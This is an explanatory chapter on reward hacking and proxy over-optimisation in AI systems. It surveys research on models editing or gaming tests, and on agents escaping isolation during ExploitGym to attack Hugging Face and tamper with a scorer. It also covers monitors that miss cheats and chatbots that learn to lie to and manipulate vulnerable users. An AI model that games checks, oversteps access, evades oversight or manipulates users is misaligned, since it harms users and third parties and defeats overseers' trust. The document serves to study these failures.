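| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises all the way down the table. The true total rises with it at first, because the system is trading things it has plenty of for things it lacks. The total peaks at 20, then falls below where it began. A designer who checked only during the first half would conclude that the score worked.

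Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something like this must happen for any fixed score that omits at least one valued attribute, under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or very bad state. This tends to happen when each attribute brings less extra benefit, or requires giving up more of the others, as it increases. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. A system that keeps pushing its score towards the maximum will then eventually bring true value below any given level, whatever algorithm it uses. The table stops at 14.1 only because diversity and wellbeing can't go below zero.

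The theorem depends on the trade-off. If a developer could make an assistant faster without using resources that accuracy needs, optimizing a score that counted only speed would not make it less accurate.

A score can also separate from its goal when it rewards a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose score includes a small reward of this kind. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 100 steps each time, while waiting at the means earns 5 points a step. Pursuing the goal averages 1 point a step, so the agent scores higher by waiting and never reaching the goal.

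### When no policy can cheat the measure

Skalse and colleagues show that it is rarely possible to find a simplified score that can always be raised without lowering true value. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either always or never cleans a given room, but not if it can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 in reward and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen earns no reward but is worth 1, so the reward ranks the worse plan higher.

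This happens in general. If policies may choose at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. This is still true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum. If the system instead chooses from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some reward function always forms an unhackable pair with the true one while ranking the policies differently and still favouring some over others. Even then, it may be impossible to make such a function just by treating some unequal policies as equal. Language models choose their words at random, so the first result is the relevant one for them.

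Calling a measure "hackable" is a weak claim, however. It means that some change in policy would raise the measure while making the true result worse, but training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy exists that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test, which a policy fails if training on the measure leaves it worse, by the true standard, than the policy it started from. The recommendation system fails this test only in the last row of the table, while the café assistant fails it after one step.

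### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring over-optimisation in a real chatbot is expensive because people have to keep judging its replies. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of replies, and used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised models from the GPT-3 family against a proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

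They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as Meta could pick from 27 variants. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. To compare stages of optimisation, they used the *KL divergence* between the final policy and the one it started from:

KL = sum over all replies of P × log(P/Q)

Here P is a reply's probability under the new policy, Q is its probability under the old one, and log is the natural logarithm. KL is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For the café assistant's three styles, KL is 0.004 after the first of the example's ten rounds and 0.74 after the last. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 2.3 for n = 27 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

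The proxy score kept climbing in both cases. The gold score climbed, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. α describes how fast the gain rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which means picking from about 1,400 replies. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

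Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart, because noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They link β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy drifts towards replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they stayed useful under more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

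The gold model is itself only a model, so the experiment measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model's judgements. Any gap between human ratings and what is good for people would be additional. The researchers did not expect such weak systems to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

### What later experiments added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which do without a reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell along the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not fix this and may have made it worse.

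The experiments of 2022 left open how much the amount of human feedback matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and mostly pursues the reward model's errors.

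The proof treats each reply's true value as a draw from a normal distribution, which makes it similar to the calculation about 27 variants. No policy can gain more than σ × √(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of those values. For best-of-27, K = 2.3 and the limit is 2.16 standard deviations. Picking the best of 27 with a perfect measure gains 2.00, so this simple method comes close to the limit.

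To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless comparisons, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. Under the formula, collecting more ratings would do little to solve the problem, since 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The experiment again used a model in place of people, and it reweighted or selected finished replies instead of training a policy.

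### Stopping early

If true value rises before it falls, a developer can stop at the peak, but the peak is hard to see because the score keeps rising past it. Gao and colleagues could see it because they had a gold model. A company could pay experts to judge a sample of replies from each saved version of the model. But if it then picks the version the experts marked highest out of 27, that version's marks will be too high, for the same reason as the scores on Chatbot Arena.

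Aouad and colleagues propose letting K grow with log(p × M), a rule that needs no gold model. Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, log(p × M) is 12.6 if p is 1 and 8.0 if p is 0.01. Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, so the rule is more useful for deciding how much to increase K as the data grow than for choosing its initial value.

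Stopping early also means a lower score, which is a disadvantage in a competition. A company that tests three equally good variants while its rival tests 27 scores 1.15 standard deviations lower on average, even though its model is just as good.

Gao and colleagues considered retraining the reward model instead of stopping. The developer trains for a while, collects new comparisons of the model's latest replies, trains a new reward model and continues. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a distance d into k such stages adds β × d × log k to the gold reward. This method reduces only the loss that β describes, and it can't correct mistakes the raters keep making.

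### Penalties for moving too far

Most developers who use human feedback also subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, so training maximises average reward − c × KL, where c is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/c) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table applies this to the café assistant.

| Penalty strength c | Flattering replies | Average worth to the user |
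|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.60 |
| No training at all | 10% | 0.62 |

The penalty limits the damage, but no strength of penalty produces an assistant better than the original. The penalty and early stopping help only if the measure and the goal move together at first.

In the 2022 experiments, the penalty did little more than early stopping would have done. It made training settle sooner, but at any given KL the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

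*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one reply in a million has a reward 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives such replies 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10, at a KL of about 0.08. Suppose also that one reply in a trillion has a reward a million points too high. Giving those once in 100,000 replies also raises the average by 10, but at a KL of only about 0.00015. By favoring ever rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average reward at almost no KL, while nearly all its replies stay the same and users gain nothing. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain of 10 would require a KL of at least 50.

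They then tested two open reward models. On ordinary chatbot text, the larger one's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. The best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would barely change the average reward. These reward models therefore seem safe from this failure, though future sources of reward may not be. The failure can't happen when the reward has an upper limit, as a thumbs-up does.

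Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. In that case, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, as long as true value has no upper bound. But they doubt that real errors are independent. The café assistant's errors are not, because approval overstates the value of the replies that are worth least.

Limiting KL on a system's actions can also be the wrong approach, because a small change in actions can lead to a very different situation. A driver who steers slightly differently at one bend may end up in a river. Kwa and colleagues report that *Correlated Proxies* proposes limiting changes in the situations a system gets into rather than in its actions. They add that heavy-tailed errors would defeat a KL penalty on situations too.

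### Combining measures

A developer can train several reward models and average their scores, so that a bad reply gets a high score only if most of the models overrate it. If any two models' errors have correlation ρ, averaging k models leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of the error variance. With ρ = 0.5, five models leave 60%, and a thousand still leave about 50%. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation, including one from 2023 that found they did not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same raters' judgements are likely to reproduce the raters' preference for flattery, and averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share.

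Adding a measure of something the score left out is more promising. If the recommendation system's designer could also count diversity, full optimisation would leave the first three attributes at 5.8 each and wellbeing at zero, for a total of 17.3. That is more than the starting value of 16 and the 14.1 from counting only two attributes, but less than the possible 20. If wellbeing could become very negative, the theorem would apply again and the extra measure would only delay the loss.

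Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore suggest updating the score as conditions change. At each stage, the designer scores the system on whatever people currently value most relative to the resources it takes. They prove that true value then improves, as long as the system wastes nothing and people revise the score often enough to keep up with the system's changes to the world. Alternatively, the designer can forbid the system from affecting anything the score omits. This also prevents the loss, but it requires a way to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down.

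### When a measure stays sound

A measure is safest when it is the goal itself. If a developer wants a program that wins chess games, counting wins under the rules works no matter how much pressure is applied. Checking the answer to a sum is nearly as safe if the developer wants only the answer.

Other measures can remain useful, depending on how their errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors weaken the measure only slightly. But if the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scorers, even though scores and results may agree well across the whole population.

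Because selection favors the highest-scoring outputs, a good overall correlation between a measure and its goal is poor evidence that the measure will still track the goal under more pressure. Experts who compare the café assistant's approval ratings with the value of its replies should therefore check the highest-rated replies separately. If value still rises with approval among those replies, a little more training is probably safe.

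## Systems that exploit their task or its scoring

About ten years ago, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Training rewarded the program for scoring points, and it scored more by circling back to the targets than by racing.

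The boat exploited a loophole in its task. A program could also interfere with the scoring itself by writing a large number straight into the score counter, without using the targets or the boat. Or a boat might ram others on its way round because the score has no penalty for collisions. Ramming earns no points, so it is only damage that the score doesn't measure.

These faults need different fixes. Giving points only for progress along the course would stop the circling, but no scoring rule helps against a program that can write its own score. The ramming continues until somebody notices it and penalizes or prohibits it.

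### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines *reward tampering* as a system's improper influence on the process that produces its reward. This definition excludes gaming a reward function, which is what the boat did.

In a running example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. It gets a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock there. If the agent rewrites the scoring program so that rocks count as diamonds, then pushes three rocks into the goal area, it observes a reward of 3, while the reward its developer intended is −3. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, a term they also apply to interfering with the human feedback that trains a reward model. An agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and falsify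 its input, for example by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera.

In the paper's terms, tampering is an "instrumental goal", a means to reward, when the agent can do it and doing it raises the reward the agent observes. Many capable systems would meet both conditions, but this shows only that tampering would raise their observed reward, not that they will ever try it in training. In an experiment the paper uses as an example, rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. They soon pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep, but each rat had to press it once before the stimulation could encourage it to press again.

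### Hard cases

Suppose a developer asks for a faster program and scores the result by its running time. The system finds that half of the calculation is unnecessary and deletes it. The developer had never thought of this but welcomes it, so it isn't reward hacking, because reward hacking uses a method the developer would reject. Altering the clock that times the program would be reward hacking, since it also improves the score but the developer would object to it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) report in *ImpossibleBench* that models such as OpenAI's o3 have done roughly this in tests.

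The training software receives only a running time in each case, so it rewards both. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, developers often want an intelligent system to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate wanted shortcuts from exploits during training.

The same report describes a task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time from there and earned its reward. It didn't tamper with the score, since the post did show the required time. Whether this was resourceful or out of bounds depends on whether the agent had permission to do that to the machine. The instruction didn't mention permission, and an agent wouldn't have it on most company computers.

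Recalling an answer from training is also hard to classify. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied models that look for existing answers to programming problems, but counted reproducing a fix seen in training as honest work. A developer who just wants the bug fixed would agree, but one who wants to know how the model handles unfamiliar problems learns nothing from the result, even though nobody did anything wrong.

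With software tests, the task and its scoring are hard to tell apart. If the developer uses a test as the score, a system that edits the test has tampered with the scoring. A system that instead writes code to recognise the test's inputs and return the expected answers has exploited a loophole. Zhong and colleagues also found models that changed what "equal" meant in their program, so that any answer matched the expected one. This is closer to tampering because it corrupts the comparison the test relies on, even though the test file is unchanged.

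### Passing tests without solving the problem

This behaviour is hard to measure because a cheat and an honest solution both pass the tests. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a model might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers, with a test that passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

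When researchers changed a single expected answer in each task from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it cheated on 54%. It cheated on 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with one changed answer.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short problems. In the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. Under the strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the repository tasks, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, but giving it a way to end the task and call for a human reduced the rate to 9%. That option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but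 the models then did worse on the versions of the tasks that could be solved honestly.

Impossible tasks are unusually likely to provoke cheating, so these rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 solvable tasks, from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The coding agents could see tests of individual features, such as the separate commands of a database, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but many of the programs failed hidden ones. Among the worst 10% of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

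Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking. The memorised table is certainly reward hacking, but a programmer who builds the parts of a database correctly and fails to make them work together may just have done a poor job. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out more generally that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, which is what incompetence would produce. More capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, where incompetence can't produce a pass. Whatever causes the *SpecBench* gap, it is still a problem for a developer who relies on visible tests.

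Models also differ in how often they exploit their tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tools and records the shortcuts they take. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models succeeded on more than 85% of the tasks, so they weren't avoiding exploits by doing nothing. DeepSeek scored R1-Zero in training by fixed rules that may have been hard to game, but this evidently didn't keep the model from gaming other scores.

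### One model, three estimates

Cheating also distorts measurements of a model's capabilities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

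The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure means assuming that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows because the model didn't go on to try. Counting it as a success means treating finding the answer as the same as working it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

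METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to approve the text before publication because METR had seen confidential information, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

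In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the material, and they warn that those agents made errors.

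According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept a cheat, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. In the reasoning the investigators saw, attempts to falsify records were always aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agents were attempting reward tampering, and the intrusion was a step towards it.

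They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI explains that its own version checked only the flag, so the effort didn't improve the score.

Impossible tasks prompted much of this behavior. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

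The incident also did damage that no score measured. Before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy activity by agents had knocked out a service that OpenAI's researchers used to distribute software. Hugging Face then had to deal with intruders in its production systems, which was an externality because the company had no part in the evaluation.

### How far training explains it

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only detailed account is OpenAI's own. The company reviewed the reasoning that models had written during training and found that cheating and unauthorised probing of their surroundings had increased over a run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Some of these attempts had earned rewards. In one, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but gained access to it and copied it. Training then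 made that behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that, in rare cases, agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels. It believes this grew out of training them to work together with an approved tool.

Selection would produce a rising rate, but OpenAI says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to the later behaviour, and this caution seems right. Showing that these particular rewards caused it would require comparing the model with a similar one that never received them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions, including whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

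Training can at least explain why the agents worked so hard at something that brought no reward. A habit that was rewarded in training can persist where it isn't rewarded, just as a sheepdog with no sheep may herd children.

The incident also bears on the dispute over whether trained systems come to want reward. The agents reasoned explicitly about what the scorer would accept, and some continued for days after they had the flag. That fits Paul Christiano's prediction better than it fits Turner's picture of a robot that cares only about rubbish. But ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the agents were pursuing a passing grade that resembled a training reward but would not have led to any update of the model.

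### Ordinary bugs or a lasting habit

Sceptics can fairly reply that bad tests explain all of this. A test contradicts its description, a repository contains the answer, or an evaluation includes tasks nobody can solve. Programmers have always fixed such bugs without needing a theory of the software's goals.

Several findings support this view. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict what it would do in another. If cheating were a stable trait, a model that cheated often in one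 setting should tend to cheat often in others.

Models can keep trying to cheat after somebody fixes the bug, which is a difficulty for the sceptics. Gui built an environment from which the answers could not leak, because the code's history contained nothing later than the problem and the agents had no network access. Gui gave recent coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects and ran each model three times on every task. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Some of what Gui counts as cheating, such as listing the software installed on the machine, could be honest troubleshooting, so the true rate may be lower.

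Gui concludes that the search is a "learned shortcut" that models acquired in training environments that did leak. This is plausible, but Gui observed only finished models, not their training. *Countdown-Code* supplies some of the missing evidence. It took models that had learned to cheat in one simple training environment and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems that were not part of that training. All of them cheated more than they had before the training. In the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were confirmed cheats.

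The arithmetic of selection suggests why removing leaks may not remove the habit. Suppose a model solves 20% of hard tasks honestly, and looking for a leaked answer costs it nothing. If no environment leaks, attempts that include a search score the same on average as attempts that don't. Training then leaves the habit where it was. If one environment in a hundred still leaks, and a search there always succeeds, attempts with a search average

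0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208

Under rejection fine-tuning, the ratio of searching to non-searching attempts then grows by 4% a round, doubling in about 18 rounds. A developer can therefore patch 99% of its leaks and still train a model to look for the rest. In practice, searching takes time, so a penalty for long attempts might slowly make it rarer.

OpenAI's repairs in the summer of 2026 had a similar result. After the July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the software service, which erased the agents' first message board and closed a known route to extra privileges. Agents set up a new board on July 8, the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as complete.

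The behaviour is also widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its own security evaluations and found that every model it checked had sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI finds no clear trend with capability and infers that how developers train a model matters a good deal. It also notes that others reported such behaviour more than a year earlier, and that training it away may not be easy.

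The sceptics are right that each cheat needs an opening and that closing openings helps. But to remove a model's habit of looking for openings, a developer has to change its training. The obvious way is to detect cheating and penalise it, but detection is imperfect. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42 to 65% on the repository tasks. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

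If a developer penalises only the cheating it detects, training favours cheating that escapes detection. METR was therefore somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

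## Systems that exploit their users

Many systems are scored by their users' ratings, clicks or time spent. If such a system raises its score by tricking its users, they may be worse off, whereas tricking an automatic scorer does the scorer no harm.

### Exploiting, persuading and pleasing

Exploiting users means gaining through their weaknesses or ignorance while leaving them worse off. A chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting with accurate figures about lung cancer doesn't do this, because it persuades him by informing him. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to think them over. They define manipulation as getting around a person's ability to reason, for example by playing on a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

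They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always harms the process, because it undermines a person's ability to make up his own mind, but it doesn't always leave him worse off. A chatbot that frightens the smoker into quitting with invented statistics has manipulated him, yet he will probably live longer. Exploiting users means leaving them worse off, so this chatbot hasn't exploited him.

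Manipulation in this sense is deliberate, so the word fits poorly for habits that nobody chose. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining "dark patterns" in chatbots as manipulative or deceptive strategies that steer users, whether a developer designed them or they emerged by accident. Exploitation doesn't require intent either, since a system can gain from people's weaknesses because training happened to reward it.

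Pleasing users is usually harmless, as when an assistant tells jokes they enjoy. But serving their interests sometimes means displeasing them, as with the plain reply about the café's rent.

A fitness app that nags is a harder case. Suppose it sends a user three reminders a day, which annoy her but get her to go running. The app gains partly because she tends to put things off, but the reminders counteract that weakness, and she gets what she signed up for. Then she sprains her ankle, and the app warns her that she is about to lose a 90-day streak. She runs on the injured ankle because she can't bear to lose the streak. Now the app gains from her weakness in a way that harms her, although its code hasn't changed.

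Suppose a man tells a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, that he is going to bed. It replies that it was just about to tell him something important. He stays for another forty minutes and is exhausted at work the next day. The app gained forty minutes of use by taking advantage of his curiosity and good manners, and he lost sleep, so it exploited him. If he was lonely and wide awake, and is glad the next day that he stayed, the reply was still manipulative but did him little harm.

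A rough test is whether users would leave a feature on if they understood how it works and what it had done to them. The runner would probably keep the reminders and turn off the streak. The test is less reliable for people who have come to depend on a product, because their dependence may lead them to defend it.

### Training an assistant on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training language models on users' ratings would lead the models to exploit those users. Companies have good reasons to train this way, since users' ratings are free, unlike those of paid raters, and satisfied users tend to come back.

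They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, which were language models told to take a user's point of view and rate the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then trained the chatbot to make the first group more likely and the second less likely, using KTO, a method that works with single ratings instead of comparisons. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

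The conversations came from about 128,000 starting prompts in four settings.

| Setting | What tended to earn high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a flight, hotel or table with a tool that always fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
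| Advice on whether to try something harmful | The user's doing it, which always turned out pleasantly | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, although the chatbot's earlier safety training might have prevented this, since training can reward only what a model already does. Slight differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the shift toward harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. A method much like rejection fine-tuning, which trained only on the best conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably.

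### Two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for the therapy setting, where many people struggling with gambling would think better of a chatbot that told them to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed vulnerable users with others who rated sensibly. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, and the vulnerable users' profiles suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot.

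When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the profiles did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why training favours this. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while the rest rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. A chatbot that is always honest averages 7.94, and one that always encourages averages 2.14. One that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 8.02, the highest average possible with these ratings. That is only 1% higher than the always-honest chatbot's average, so a developer who watched the average rating would hardly notice the change.

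Standard tests didn't reveal this behaviour either. Even chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored no worse than before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the differences in scores disappeared. The tests contained nothing like the profiles that triggered the behaviour.

### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. But the chatbot did better on the public tests, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

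They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Users would soon have discovered the lie, but they could mistake the question for concern. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

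When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training, it almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply, so these justifications may not reveal the chatbot's motives.

### What simulated users can show

All the users were simulated, and in three of the four settings they ran on the same Llama model that the chatbot started from, so the chatbot may partly have learned to please a language model's imitation of a gullible person. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including the booking tool that never works and the harmful choices that always turn out well.

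They answer that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They argue that this only requires a small fraction of real users to sometimes reward replies that are bad for them. Repeatedly training a chatbot on real people with addictions would be expensive and might be unethical. They also point to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real raters that wrong answers were right. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

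This is a good answer to the objection that the result is an artefact, since it would be surprising if no real user ever gave a thumbs-up to bad advice. But it doesn't show how often commercial training has this effect. Real users also have longer memories than the simulated ones, which rated a conversation of one or two exchanges and never returned, so a gambler who loses his savings might come back and complain.

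### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on the ratings of real users. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

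OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of users, each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

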